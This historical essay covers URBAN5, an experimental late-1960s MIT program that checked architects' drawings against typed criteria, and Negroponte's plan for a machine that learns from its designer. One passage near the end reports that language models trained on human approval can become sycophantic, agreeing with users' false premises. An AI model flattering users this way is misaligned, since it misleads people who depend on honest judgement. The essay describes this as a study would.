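# Nicholas Negroponte's URBAN5 and what it taught him about machines that converse with designers

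## What URBAN5 was and how it worked

URBAN5 was an experimental computer system of the late 1960s for designing groups of buildings and the ground around them. The architect Nicholas Negroponte and the structural engineer Leon Groisser developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with IBM's Cambridge Scientific Center. A designer drew a scheme on a screen and typed remarks about it in English, including criteria the scheme should meet. The program compared the drawing with the criteria and displayed a message when the two conflicted. Negroponte, who later co-founded the MIT Media Lab, came to consider URBAN5 a failure, and his reasons shaped his writing over the following years about machines that work with designers.

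URBAN5 was primarily an experiment in conversation and secondarily a design tool. *Cybernetic Architecture Peculiarities* (Zawadzki, 2024) quotes a paper in which Negroponte and Groisser wrote that they had developed the system to study "the desirability and feasibility of conversing with a machine" about environmental design, by which they meant the design of built surroundings. They wanted to know whether a program could keep up such a conversation and whether an architect would want it to.

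### Drawing with a machine and typing to one

In the mid-1960s, "computer-aided design" was the name of a research effort, and few architects had any experience of it. Correia, Paio and Soares (2018), in *Architectural Design Digital Change*, trace the term to Steven Coons and Robert Mann, who taught engineering design at MIT. The US Air Force funded their project in the hope of finding better ways to design and make aircraft and missiles. Coons and his co-director, Douglas Ross, disagreed about the aim. Ross wanted a program that would work through a design automatically, while Coons wanted a person at the screen, using the computer to work out something they could not fully specify at the start.

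Three hours of machine time cost as much as a trainee engineer earned in a month, which partly explains why the early industrial users were car and aerospace companies. Knight (1992), in *Explorations of Computer-Based Design Tools for Urban Design Projects*, dates the first purchases by architecture firms to the 1970s. Even then, the firms mostly wanted an "electronic pencil" for producing construction documents.

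The best-known product of the MIT work was Sketchpad, which Ivan Sutherland completed in 1963 on the room-sized TX-2 computer. The user drew and altered lines with a light pen, a stylus whose position on the screen the computer could detect, and the lines changed as the pen moved. In a 1964 television film, Coons explained that Sketchpad let a person talk to a computer by drawing instead of speaking aloud. That December, Coons presented Sketchpad to a congress of architects in Boston. Correia and colleagues recount that Walter Gropius, the founder of the Bauhaus, spoke on the same day and still assumed that architects would use the machine through a programmer. Sketchpad removed the need for that programmer, but it handled only geometry. It could keep two lines parallel, but a user could not type in that a rectangle was a flat and needed a balcony.

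MIT's famous example of a program that people conversed with by typing was Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which he described in print in 1966. It matched patterns in the words of a typed sentence and made a reply out of them. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, and that its fame as the first chatbot has hidden this. In its best-known role, ELIZA played a psychotherapist, so it didn't need to know anything about the subjects people raised. Weizenbaum later explained that a psychiatrist can ask a patient to talk about the fishing fleet in San Francisco without seeming ignorant about fishing.

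Negroponte and Groisser's URBAN5 could check a typed sentence about access to the outdoors only if the sentence corresponded to something in the drawing. The program therefore needed to combine drawing, as in Sketchpad, with typed conversation, as in ELIZA, and it needed a link between the two that neither of those programs had.

### People, sponsors and dates

Negroponte had trained as an architect at MIT. Coons had taught him and was one of the advisers on his master's thesis, which dealt with simulating by computer what a person perceives while moving through a city. When Coons took a year away to work with Sutherland at Harvard, he invited Negroponte to teach the computer-aided design seminar in the mechanical engineering department. Groisser had been involved even earlier. In the acknowledgements of his bachelor's thesis, *Systems of Urban Growth*, Negroponte names Groisser as one of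 two people who had guided him through the work.

Writers date URBAN5 anywhere from 1966 to 1970. Vardouli, who interviewed Negroponte, writes in *Design-for-Empowerment-for-Design* (2012) that the project began in 1966 under the joint sponsorship of the IBM centre and MIT and ran for two years. The publications fit her account well. In 1967, IBM issued a report by the pair, "URBAN 5: An On-Line Urban Design Partner", and the planning journal *Ekistics* carried an article. In June 1968 they gave a paper, "URBAN 5: A Machine That Discusses Urban Design", at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It was not printed until the proceedings came out as Moore's *Emerging methods in environmental design and planning* (1970). Many later writers cite the paper as a work of 1970, but it describes a system from 1966 to 1968.

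The historian Molly Wright Steenson writes in *The Architecture Machine Group and The Media Lab* that URBAN5 grew out of a class on computer-aided urban design that Negroponte and Groisser began teaching in 1968. The IBM report came out the year before, so the system cannot have started in that class, though the two men may well have gone on developing it with students. Steenson's blog post *Misfits and architecture machines* dates the program to 1967, which is compatible with Vardouli's chronology if it refers to the first report. One of Steenson's texts dates the founding of the Architecture Machine Group, Negroponte and Groisser's MIT laboratory, to 1967, and the other to 1968. On either date, URBAN5 began before the laboratory that writers usually credit with it.

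A smaller disagreement concerns who funded URBAN5. Correia and colleagues write that military funding went into all of the group's early projects, including URBAN5, while Vardouli names only IBM and MIT as sponsors. Vardouli's claim is more specific, and the existence of a report in IBM's own series supports it.

URBAN5 has also been dated to 1970 through confusion with SEEK, a different project that the Architecture Machine Group showed at the Jewish Museum in New York that year. *Terms and Conditions* (2019), a published interview with Negroponte, opens with a photograph captioned "URBAN 5: SEEK, 1970". *CityScopeAR* (2019), a paper on a later urban design tool, correctly describes SEEK as a computer-controlled environment of small blocks with gerbils living among them. URBAN5's user, by contrast, was a human designer, and its buildings existed only in the computer.

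### A session with URBAN5

The designer sat at a screen with a light pen, a keyboard for typing English and a separate panel of buttons. Photographs from 1969, which Zawadzki reproduces, show buttons with labels such as "topo", "draw", "surface" and "social". The "topo" button presumably called up the terrain. Zawadzki attributes the panel to small screens and the lack of graphical interfaces, which would later put such commands on the display.

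It is harder to establish which computer ran URBAN5. Correia and colleagues mention an IBM 360/67 mainframe, but they connect it with the Architecture Machine, the laboratory's own computer, which they say also ran URBAN5. Steenson's post says the Architecture Machine came after URBAN5, as a response to its shortcomings. The passage from Correia and colleagues is therefore weak evidence for the equipment used from 1966 to 1968.

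At the start of a first session, the user typed a name, which the program used in later messages. The user then built a scheme by placing symbols on a grid, choosing what each stood for (a building, a tree) and setting properties such as height. One of the photographs shows a section, which is a vertical slice through a building, and another shows the same kind of scheme in three dimensions. According to Zawadzki, the designer could move around and make adjustments in the three-dimensional view while the typed dialogue went on.

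The program stored the scheme behind these pictures as a collection of cubes, each three metres on a side and with its own characteristics. Correia and colleagues relate this to the "blocks world" of artificial intelligence research, a deliberately simple domain that a program can describe completely. Three metres is about the height of a storey and the width of a small room, so one cube can represent a usable piece of a building.

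Representing buildings as cubes on a grid made it easy for URBAN5 to answer questions about a design. Each cube had a position and at most six neighbours that shared a face with it, so the program could find what was next to a room by looking up the adjoining places on the grid. Doing this with free-form outlines would have taken much more geometry. But the cubes also limited designers to coarse forms, which they composed by adding box to box in a way that Negroponte later associated with Habitat, the Montreal housing complex of stacked concrete units.

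Correia and colleagues also say that URBAN5 had a robotic arm for moving the cubes. This must be a mistake, because URBAN5's three-metre cubes existed only as data. The arm belonged to SEEK, whose blocks measured five centimetres.

#### Stating a criterion

The designer entered a scheme by drawing it and typed sentences to say what it should achieve. The 1970 paper contains an example exchange, which Zawadzki reprints.

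The designer types that all studios must have outdoor access. The program replies that it does not understand. The designer rephrases the request as "access to the outdoors" and gets the same reply. On the third attempt, the designer types that a one-room residential unit must have outdoor access. The program accepts this and says that from then on it will take "studios" to mean one-room residential units.

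The designer first guessed that "outdoor access" had caused the trouble and rephrased that part in the second sentence. The third sentence went back to "outdoor access" and succeeded, so the program could handle that phrase all along but didn't know the word "studios". Its reply gave no hint of this, so the designer had to find the unknown word by trial. Once a sentence got through, the program connected the unknown word in the failed sentences with the known phrase in the same position and stored the pair as synonyms. The designer supplied the definition by rephrasing the sentence and never had to open a dictionary or write an entry.

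Zawadzki does not specify whether anybody had this exchange with the machine or whether Negroponte and Groisser composed it to illustrate the idea. If they composed it, it is evidence of what they were aiming at but much weaker evidence of what the program could do.

#### Checking the scheme

Because the form was made of cubes and the criterion was stated in terms that the program could interpret, the program could check one against the other. Neither Zawadzki nor Vardouli sets out the routine that URBAN5 used, so the following test is a reconstruction of how a model of this kind could be checked. To test whether one-room units have outdoor access, a program could go through the cubes in each unit and inspect their neighbours. The unit might pass if at least one neighbouring place is open air, and it would fail if other rooms enclose it on every side. A real test would also have to define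 access. A person can't step outside through a solid wall, so the program would need to know about doors, or about surfaces that a person can pass through, and perhaps about the height above the ground.

When the program detected a failure, it addressed the designer by name. Two photographs of the screen survive in the publications of 1969. One shows a message telling a user called Ted that many conflicts are occurring, and the other shows the question "Don't you think you should stop, Ted?" The first message reports on the state of the design, while the second advises Ted on how to behave but leaves the decision to him. A run of unresolved conflicts may have triggered the second message, though Zawadzki does not explain the rule.

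A conflict in this sense was a mismatch between the designer's drawing and a requirement the designer had typed. The program could correctly detect that a studio lacked access to the outdoors without having to judge whether the design was any good. This kept the task within reach of a computer of the time, but it also meant that the check's usefulness depended on what the designer had thought to type.

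### Why its makers called it a partner

Negroponte and Groisser used the word "partner" in the title of their 1967 report, and Negroponte used it again in the title of a paper on URBAN5 that he published in a 1969 Yale volume. "On-line", the other term in the 1967 title, meant that the user worked directly with a running computer, at a time when many people still handed in jobs on punched cards and came back for the results.

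Vardouli contrasts this with the common view of computer-aided design in those years as help with drafting. Negroponte wanted a machine that would assist while the architect was still conceiving the design. When he and Groisser applied to the National Science Foundation for a later project, they described URBAN5 as the first and largest comprehensive system to assist architects with the activities "they call 'design'", as distinct from writing specifications, preparing working drawings or keeping accounts. "First and largest" may be an exaggeration, since it comes from a funding application. But the program does support the distinction between design and drafting, because it could use a sentence about outdoor access, which a drafting aid would not need.

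They argued that designers needed a partner because an architect can keep only so many requirements in mind and examine only a small part of the range of possible schemes. A computer could test each change against every criterion. Vardouli reports that Negroponte wrote in 1975 that he had assumed computers would be useful for checking more constraints than a designer could. Faster drawing would not solve this problem, and in *Toward a Theory of Architecture Machines* Negroponte thought it could make matters worse. He complained that most studies of computer-aided design offered "more fashionable and faster (though rarely cheaper)" ways of doing what designers already did. Since existing practice did not seem to work, speeding it up would spread bad architecture more widely.

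Even if all of this is true, "partner" may be the wrong word. Coons had called the computer a "perfect slave" that would take over repetitive work and leave the creative part to the human being. A program that tests a drawing against rules typed in by its user fits that description fairly well, because although it alerts the designer to conflicts, the designer supplied those rules.

URBAN5 was supposed to rise above this by adapting to the individual designer. After the exchange about studios, Negroponte and Groisser predicted that a designer's copy of the system would in time bear so little resemblance to the original that they might not recognise it. The program would first teach the user how to work with it, then learn from the user, and eventually carry on a real dialogue. They introduced the prediction with the words "in theory". In the only example of learning that Zawadzki quotes from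 the paper, the program learned a new meaning for "studios", which amounted to a synonym.

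## Why Negroponte judged URBAN5 a failure

Negroponte judged URBAN5 a failure because it could not adapt to its user and its dialogue was too primitive. *Misfits and architecture machines* paraphrases this verdict, and what he published at the time was at least as harsh. In his 1970 book *The Architecture Machine*, he wrote that playing is a way of learning, but that URBAN5 had never been sophisticated enough to play and had instead "inexhaustibly printed garbage".

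He added to the list in 1975, in a collection he edited called *Reflections on Computer Aids to Design and Architecture*. He complained that URBAN5 took only explicit input, meaning what the user told it outright. He also thought that he had misjudged what designers needed from a computer, and that the program had copied an architectural fashion. By then his interests had changed. Vardouli quotes him from the same collection as saying that artificial intelligence was still distant, so he would sooner remove the architect, and let people design their own homes, than build a machine to emulate one. He had left the project some seven years before he made the 1975 complaints, which concern its assumptions more than its performance.

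### Adapting and conversing

Negroponte and Groisser had predicted far-reaching changes in each designer's copy of URBAN5, but the only recorded change is the synonym for "studios". A synonym does not affect how many conflicts the program lets pass before it displays a message, or the advice in that message. On this evidence, two architects who each used URBAN5 for a year would have ended up with copies that differed only in vocabulary.

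Architects work in different ways. One may sketch loosely, break every requirement for an hour and tidy up at the end, while another adds a room at a time and keeps the scheme in order throughout. A run of conflicts is routine for the first but a sign of trouble for the second. If URBAN5 asked both whether they should stop, it would annoy at least one. To do better, it would have to record how each person worked and adjust its behaviour to fit.

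Vardouli's account of why the project ended suggests the same conclusion. She writes that Negroponte stopped work after two years because he realised that the system could "really change itself" to reflect one designer's attitudes. The phrase comes from the pair's 1971 application to the National Science Foundation. This would be an odd reason to stop if URBAN5 could already do it. She probably means that Negroponte had seen what such a system might do and had concluded that URBAN5 was the wrong place to start.

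In his 1969 paper in the Yale volume, Negroponte blamed URBAN5's failure on the attempt to give users the generality they needed by brute force, which presumably meant programming each service and each acceptable phrase in advance. He compared the result to a building with its cornerstone in the wrong place, because programmers find it very hard to replace the assumptions they started from. His proposed remedy that year was a machine that could improve itself.

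Negroponte's complaint about primitive dialogue is vaguer, since Steenson's post does not specify which part of the conversation he meant. The exchange about studios shows one weakness, which is that the program never showed which word it couldn't recognize. A human colleague would have asked what a studio was. Programmers could probably have fixed this, because a program that looks up words in a vocabulary can also display the one it failed to find.

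A second, more serious weakness is that each sentence in the exchange is a complete requirement that makes sense by itself. People talking over a drawing are more likely to say "no, the other side" or "same as last time", which nobody can interpret without the drawing and the earlier conversation. Nothing in the surviving examples suggests that URBAN5 could have handled such remarks.

### What the designer did not type

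URBAN5 worked from what the designer drew, typed and selected with the buttons. Vardouli reports that Negroponte soon became critical of this. Designers leave a lot unsaid because it seems too obvious to mention or because they haven't discovered it yet. A program that checks only stated criteria is therefore least useful early on, when the designer has stated few criteria and may not believe in them.

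Every session contained other evidence of what the designer wanted. A designer who redraws the same corner five times is probably unhappy with it, and one who always places the trees before the buildings probably cares about the site. URBAN5 received these actions through the light pen and keyboard as they happened, but it treated them as instructions to carry out and drew no conclusions from them.

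Negroponte also regretted assuming that a computer would help designers mainly by catching violations of constraints, which was his reason for building a checker. The assumption is partly right, because people forget requirements and a large housing scheme has many. But much of the difficulty in design lies in deciding which requirements should take priority when they can't all be met. A list of conflicts doesn't help with that decision, and a longer list may make it harder.

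### A criterion broken on purpose

In a hypothetical session, a designer types that every one-room residential unit must have outdoor access, then draws a row of six studios, each with one side open to the air. Later the designer places a roofed winter garden against the open side of the sixth studio, which now has something built on every side. The designer remembers the criterion but has decided that people in this corner would rather share a warm garden than each have a cold balcony. The program inspects the cubes around the sixth studio, finds no open air and reports a conflict.

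The report is correct, but the program cannot determine what the conflict means. If the designer made a mistake, the drawing is wrong. If the designer no longer cares about outdoor access, the criterion is out of date. If the sixth studio is an exception, both the drawing and the criterion should stay as they are. In each case, the program holds the same stored requirement and the same arrangement of cubes that breaks it.

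Most of Negroponte's complaints apply to this small episode:

- **Explicit input.** A person watching would probably guess that the designer meant it, having seen the garden go in without hesitation and the trees go in after it. The program made no use of such clues.
- **Constraint checking.** The message tells the designer something the designer already knows. Catching violations is useful when they are oversights, and this one is a decision.
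- **Dialogue.** The designer might type that the winter garden counts as outdoors here. The only learning on record was a synonym that applied from then on, so even if the program accepted the sentence, it might treat every later winter garden as open air.
- **Adaptation.** If the designer makes the same exception in the next three projects, the program will report the same conflict three more times.

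Without understanding anything, the program could have displayed a question such as "Did you intend this?" and stored the answer. That would settle the case of the sixth studio, but with dozens of conflicts the session would turn into a questionnaire. The designer also might not have an answer yet, because people often break a requirement just to see what the scheme looks like without it.

### Designing by adding boxes

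Negroponte also criticised URBAN5's building blocks. Vardouli quotes him as writing that URBAN5 "mimicked the additive genre of composition", which he described as popular in school at the time and epitomised in Habitat. An architect can also start with a large mass and carve rooms out of it, or draw a continuous wall around a courtyard. Three-metre cubes make both methods awkward, so the program had a local taste built into it, even though its makers meant it to serve any designer.

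This fault is harder for a user to notice than a bad reply, because no message appears when the grid rules something out. A designer who wants a curved wall finds no way to enter one and may stop thinking about curved walls. *A Computer-Aided Participatory Design System* (Handel, 1975), a master's thesis from the Architecture Machine Group, describes this effect in users of IMAGE, an MIT program that tried to arrange floor plans automatically. They often ended up thinking in the program's limited terms. Handel warned that if the program had no model of materials, the user would not be considering materials either.

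Handel also mentions an MIT experiment in which people tried to design their own homes. They made no progress while they treated rooms as solids with areas. Once somebody showed them how to draw the plan as a planar graph, with dots for rooms and lines for the connections between them, they readily found the cause of the difficulty and adjusted their designs.

In the same thesis, however, people who worked with dots and lines still kept the sizes of rooms, the outline of the building and the features of the site in mind, although the diagram showed none of these. A simplified picture therefore does not always narrow the user's thinking. Cubes may narrow it more than dots because a cube already looks like a decision about the shape of a room, which a dot leaves open. If so, cubes were a poor choice for the early stage of design that URBAN5 was supposed to serve. But none of these people were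 using URBAN5, and those in the home-design experiment were novices.

### The case for a checker

Negroponte did not always write about URBAN5 as a failure. In the 1971 application, the claim that it was the first and largest system of its kind comes one page before the remark about a system that changes itself. Both suit a request for money, since the claim shows what the applicants had achieved and the remark what remained to be done. But "first" and "largest" describe the system's scope, and a system could be both and still work badly.

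A better defence is that checking is useful even from a program that understands nothing. Handel argued along these lines, though not about URBAN5. He thought computers had done poorly at solving design problems and should act as drawing aids and critics instead. His evidence was the history of IMAGE, which often failed to find an arrangement even in simple cases where the user could see one. By 1975 its most successful application left the arranging to people and only tested designs they had produced in the ordinary way.

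Handel's own system, U-DESIGN, ran its tests in the background, so the user never had to request a test or wait for one. The computer served one person at a time and normally sat idle between commands, and the program used that time to test the current layout. If the user changed something, the program threw away the unfinished result and began again.

The results appeared in the drawing itself wherever possible. In a planar graph, crossing lines show which connections interfere and where, and Handel considered this far more effective than a sentence giving the same information. In U-DESIGN's other kind of diagram, which showed rooms as rectangles, a badly placed room drifted across the screen towards a better position. The movement showed which room was badly placed and roughly how badly.

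This approach would remove much of the trouble with the winter garden. The program would visibly mark the sixth studio, and a designer who had enclosed it on purpose could ignore the mark and keep working. The program still couldn't distinguish a mistake from a change of mind, but its error would hardly disrupt the designer's work. URBAN5 instead displayed a question, addressed to Ted by name, about whether he should stop. Such a message implies a judgement about what Ted is doing, and the program had no basis for one.

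On this view, URBAN5's checking was sound and its conversational manner was the mistake. But Handel had programmed only a few demonstration features, so U-DESIGN shows that background testing was possible, not that architects would have wanted it. Background testing also needed a computer with time to spare, which was hard to come by in 1967. It would not have satisfied Negroponte either, because he wanted a partner rather than a good instrument.

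### No record of trials with users

Progressive Architecture's *Architects Learn About Computer Graphics* (1968) suggests that outsiders may have valued URBAN5 for its simpler services. It describes a film Negroponte made of the system, which audiences saw at conferences in New Haven and Chicago. A designer sketched a building with the light pen and filled in spaces, exits and windows, while the screen showed room areas, shadows and the distances between points. The magazine called this a "wealth of data" and did not mention conversation in English. Its reporter noted that the architects who attended wanted to know how computer graphics could help their practices.

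A film made by the system's own developer could not show whether architects would find URBAN5 useful. It showed that URBAN5 could produce the data, but an architect with a deadline might have found the system slow or irritating, or useful in spite of its dialogue. Steenson describes a "demo or die" ethos that later developed in the Architecture Machine Group, where students continually showed their projects to visitors and made sure that the technology worked at least well enough to convey the idea.

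No record of a user trial of URBAN5 has come to light. The photographs show that somebody used the name Ted at the screen, but not whether Ted was a working architect, a student or one of the developers. Negroponte's verdict therefore rests on the judgement of URBAN5's makers, who were comparing it with the partner they had hoped to build. An architect who only wanted to know which studios lacked outdoor access might have judged it less harshly.

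## Negroponte's 1969 plan for a machine that learns from its designer

In *Toward a Theory of Architecture Machines* (1969), a four-page paper for schools of architecture, Negroponte proposed a machine that would start out knowing little and learn from one designer. This was his remedy for a program that could not adapt. He called the machine, which nobody had yet built, an architecture machine. He wanted it to learn about architecture, and perhaps to learn how to learn about it.

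The paper starts from Negroponte's complaint that speeding up existing practice would only multiply bad architecture. He thought large problems were too complex for architects to handle, and that architects ignored small ones because they seemed trivial. He quoted an estimate that less than 5 per cent of the housing built in the United States benefited from a design professional's skills. Software that took over the drudgery would give architects more time for the work they already enjoyed, but most housing would still be built without them. A machine might take on the neglected work if it could respond to small, changing facts about individual residents. Nobody could program all those responses in advance, so the machine would have to work some of them out for itself.

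Negroponte thought that a designer who gives a machine step-by-step instructions for solving a specific problem is clearly the author of the solution. If the designer instead tells the machine how to find a method for solving the problem, authorship becomes ambiguous. Once the machine can find a method of finding a method, the answer "probably belongs to the machine". He expected the machine's creativity to become as separate from the designer's as our actions are from our grandparents' teaching.

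The comparison with grandparents is limited because a grandchild learns from hundreds of people. An architecture machine would learn mainly from one, so its designs might stay recognisably that person's for a long time.

### Five parts and a parking problem

A machine with no built-in structure could in theory design good buildings by chance. Negroponte adapted the argument about monkeys at typewriters, saying that monkeys doodling at random would eventually draw every great work of architecture, but also Levittown, the mass-produced suburb. To narrow the search, he proposed five parts for the machine. He described each part briefly but didn't give an algorithm for any of them.

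Negroponte mentioned parking, elevators and plumbing as recurring subproblems. He mentioned parking only in connection with the rote apparatus, so the rest of the following example is an illustration.

The heuristic mechanism would handle problems new to the machine by trying procedures that had worked on apparently similar ones. It would probably have no specific rules when it arrived at the architect's office and would acquire them there. Suppose an architect asks for parking for the first time, for a block of forty flats. The machine has previously laid out a delivery yard, so it tries the yard's rules, which put vehicles on the street side with room to turn. The architect changes this to a single row of cars along the front of the building, which gives the machine a response it can use again.

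After repeated encounters, the rote apparatus would take over. It would store a situation, or a basic part of one, with a response, and retrieve that response when something similar came up. For example, after several housing projects it would have stored "block of flats on a street" with the response "single row along the front", so the machine would no longer have to reason from delivery yards. The apparatus would start with a small stock of situations it could already handle.

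The conditioning device would turn the most familiar responses into habits. It would respond to standard events, from either the problem or the heuristic and rote mechanisms, in a fixed way without consulting the memory. For example, the row of cars would appear as soon as the architect outlined a block of flats. If the next block fronted a canal, the prediction would fail, the habit would fade, and another part of the machine would take over the problem.

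A reflex is harder to distinguish from a memory in a computer than in an animal, because a computer can look up a stored response without thought, too. The conditioning device's real contribution is a rule for dropping responses that have stopped working.

The reward selector would only choose among actions that the other parts started. It would pick those that a "teacher" liked, based on signs of happiness or disappointment. The teacher could be the designer, the inhabitants or a separate apparatus that watched over the process. If the architect looked pleased whenever the cars lined up along the front, the machine would keep putting them there.

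The last part would forget. If the city stopped requiring one space per flat, the stored row of forty would be obsolete, along with any rule of thumb or habit based on it. Negroponte wanted information to lose significance over time and eventually disappear, which he called exponential forgetting. Exponential decay removes the same fraction in every period. He gave no rate, but with a half-life of one year, a rule would keep about 3 per cent of its weight after five years. A sound rule for a rare case, such as parking on a flood plain, would fade as fast as a bad one. Negroponte also wanted the machine to forget information that had become irrelevant, but he didn't explain how it would detect irrelevance.

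A bigger gap is that the heuristic, rote and conditioning mechanisms all depend on judging whether a new situation resembles an old one, and the paper doesn't explain how the machine would do this. A clinic and a block of flats can have the same outline but need quite different parking. If the machine compared them by outline, it would wrongly apply the habits it had learned from one to the other.

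### One machine per designer

These five parts would sit in the architect's office, in a machine with its own processor and memory that worked for that architect 24 hours a day. The machine could connect over telephone lines to a parent machine shared by all the local machines. The parent would have powerful processors and a large memory for material such as product catalogues, drawing standards, zoning laws and population figures. A local machine would call the parent to use its computing power, look something up, or communicate with other architects and their machines.

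For the forty flats, the local machine would store where this architect likes to put cars, and the parent would supply the number of parking spaces the zoning law requires. This separates personal habits from shared facts, so a change in the law would have to be entered only once.

It is less clear what would happen to the habits when the machines communicated with each other. Negroponte wrote that heuristics could come from talking to one designer or from observing many. If local machines exchanged what they had learned, one architect's row of cars could appear in offices where nobody had chosen it. The network would then spread bad architecture, as he feared faster drafting would.

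### Working back from a form to its criteria

Much research at the time tried to make a computer generate a form from a list of criteria. Negroponte wanted a machine to do the reverse and infer the criteria from a form. He objected that people usually phrase a criterion with a solution already in mind, which narrows the range of goals. Someone who types "forty parking spaces in front" has ruled out a shared garage before the program starts.

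He planned to try the idea on simple block models, which the machine would view through a mechanical eye. Anthony Platt was doing the work in MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory with Seymour Papert, Groisser and Negroponte. It was one of four experiments aimed at building an architecture machine, and the Ford Foundation paid for it.

The machine would look at a model, try to recognise it and extract characteristics such as recurring patterns and the designer's intents. It would then request another, until it had seen ten models that answered ten simple problem statements. Finally, it would receive an eleventh statement and generate its own solution, which Negroponte expected to be in the vernacular of the first ten. He conceded that such a machine would be "more of a mannerist than a student", meaning that it would imitate a style.

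Even that might be hard with ten examples. A feature that appears in half of all models by chance would appear in all ten about once in 1,024 times. A machine tracking a thousand such unrelated features would find about one meaningless regularity on average. A designer's accidental habits would add more. If all ten models had their parking on the north side, the designer might have wanted the south side for gardens, or the street might have been to the north each time.

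Counterexamples would help the machine learn. Patrick Winston's program at MIT, from which Negroponte later reprinted drawings, learned what counted as a "house" made of blocks by comparing examples with near misses, structures that fell just short of being one. The ten-model exercise had no near misses. The machine would presumably also have needed the first ten statements to respond to the eleventh, so the designer would still have put part of the intention into words.

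It is unclear whether the machine ever reached its eleventh problem. In *Soft Architecture Machines*, published some years later, Negroponte wrote that experiments with machines that learn had "produced very few results" and that none of his group's results yet showed intelligent behaviour. He wondered whether a machine that could recognise a pile of cubes was any closer to recognising a Swiss chalet in a pasture. He also quoted Marvin Minsky, Papert's colleague, who thought it more productive for the time being to study how people understand what they are told than to focus on what they discover for themselves. Negroponte admitted that Minsky's approach, which put knowledge directly into the program, produced results faster.

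A later project in the laboratory tested a related assumption, that a machine could infer what people meant from the way they drew. In *Graphical Input Through Machine Recognition of Sketches* (1976), Herot described HUNCH, a set of programs that used the speed of the pen as a clue to intent and took a quickly drawn line less literally than a slow one. HUNCH worked better for some people than for others, apparently because the programmer had built in one particular way of sketching. Herot concluded that even the most basic inferences also required knowledge of the drawing's subject, the conventions of its field and the stage the design had reached, so adjusting HUNCH to each user would not have been enough. This counts against the 1969 plan to the extent that the plan relied on familiarity with one designer to supply that knowledge.

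### Learning from approval

Negroponte called the design of the reward selector crucial because bad architecture could escalate as easily as good. He wrote that the selector must not turn the machine into "the minion or bootlicker of bad design". With the row of cars, for example, residents on the ground floor may hate having headlights in their windows. If the architect does all the teaching, the machine never receives their complaints, and each approving look makes the row more likely next time.

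As some protection, he suggested that inhabitants could also act as teachers, that the selector could observe the designer's goals as well as the results, and that simulations could test a scheme without the designer's knowledge. But a simulation needs a standard to test against. If the architect sets it, the test may only repeat the architect's taste. If somebody else sets it, the machine no longer serves one designer quite as the plan promised. The paper also does not settle whose reaction should count when the architect is happy and the residents are not.

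Language models trained on human approval can develop a similar fault. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to score well on those predictions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people favour answers that match a user's premises, the reward model can learn to reward agreement, and further training can make the language model more likely to agree with false premises. The reward selector might be even more prone to this fault, because its usual teacher would be the person whose work needed criticism. Flattery about a design may also be harder to catch than flattery about a proof, which a mathematician can check, because a badly placed row of cars may look fine until people move in.

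### Taube's and Dreyfus's objections

One of the two opponents of machine intelligence cited in the paper is Mortimer Taube, a librarian trained in philosophy who published *Computers and Common Sense* in 1961. According to Bardi's *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (2024), one of his main targets was the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented as a simulation of human problem-solving. Taube objected that its abstract rules worked in controlled settings but had little to do with how people solve problems in context. He also accused researchers of treating an explanation as established merely because it could be true. Negroponte's plan is open to that charge because it describes what five mechanisms would do if they existed, and it doesn't state what result would count as failure in the ten-model exercise.

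The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more detailed case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He accepted that a computer could learn associations by repetition and acquire conditioned reflexes, since neither depends on meaning or context. That allows for much of the rote apparatus and the conditioning device, but the heuristic mechanism is more vulnerable. Dreyfus used the example of betting on horses, where age, jockey and past performance are usually enough to go on, but a horse's allergy to goldenrod may decide a race. A program that examined every possibly relevant fact would never finish, and one that ignored facts like the allergy would sometimes miss the decisive one. Similarly, a street market might block the row of cars every Saturday, and nothing in the machine's earlier projects would prompt it to check for one.

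Dreyfus also argued that people often begin with a vague unease and discover what they need only when something relieves it. A programmer therefore can't always enter those needs as fixed data. This objection is serious for URBAN5's typed criteria but weaker for the reward selector, because a designer can like a layout without being able to explain why. It becomes stronger when the selector has to evaluate goals, as Negroponte wanted, since the designer may not have definite goals yet.

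Dreyfus's objection to the 1969 plan still stands, because the plan left the problem of relevance to heuristics that nobody had written. But he was wrong about how close artificial intelligence was to its limits. He thought there would always be chess games that people could win and machines could not, and computers have long since overtaken the best human players.

Negroponte did not reply with an argument. He wrote that the idea of speaking with a machine that can see was offensive to Taube and obvious to Minsky, and would be ordinary to the next generation. He mentioned Dreyfus only in a footnote. Papert, who was helping with the block models, answered Dreyfus at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Papert complained that people praised Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions and didn't care about the quality of the arguments.

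Negroponte and Dreyfus agreed more than the footnote suggests, since Dreyfus also recommended that people and computers work together. Dreyfus wanted the person to structure the problem and the machine to work out the details, but Negroponte hoped his machine would eventually challenge and question the designer, and so help decide what the problem was.

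## What Negroponte concluded about context and meaning

To challenge a designer's view of a problem, a machine would have to recognise when a rule fits the case and when it doesn't. Negroponte doubted that a fixed set of rules could do this. *Misfits and architecture machines* quotes his 1970 book, where he wrote that any design procedure or rule is "tenuous, if not subversive, when used out of context or regardless of context". For instance, URBAN5's example criterion that every studio must have outdoor access makes sense on a quiet street, but beside a motorway it may give each tenant a balcony too noisy to sit on. Negroponte concluded that a design machine needed artificial intelligence.

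Negroponte developed the argument in *Soft Architecture Machines*, which he finished in 1972 and published in 1975. He contrasted architecture with aeroplane design, which stays the same whether the passengers are Italian or English. An architect has to allow for local traditions and residents' whims, and rarely has all the relevant information. He thought accomplished architects tended to be old because experience fills some of the gaps.

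### Where meaning comes from

For Negroponte, context came from a person's experience and state of mind at the time. He quoted Avery Johnson, a researcher interested in soft robots, who pointed out that "Get undressed" means one thing in a doctor's office and another in the back seat of a car. Johnson warned that neither the office nor the car is itself the context. A program could therefore store the location correctly and still misinterpret the remark.

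He set this against the work of Jay Forrester, who simulated the growth and decline of cities by computer. Forrester wanted one model that would suit New York, Calcutta or a gold-rush camp with different parameters. Negroponte objected that this treated context as part of the data. His objection is more convincing as a claim that nobody can list every relevant fact in advance than as a claim that storing facts about a place is useless. A program with a record of the motorway could at least flag the balconies. But one resident may hate a north-facing room that another, who paints, would choose for its light, and a programmer would have to know that the second resident paints to include that fact.

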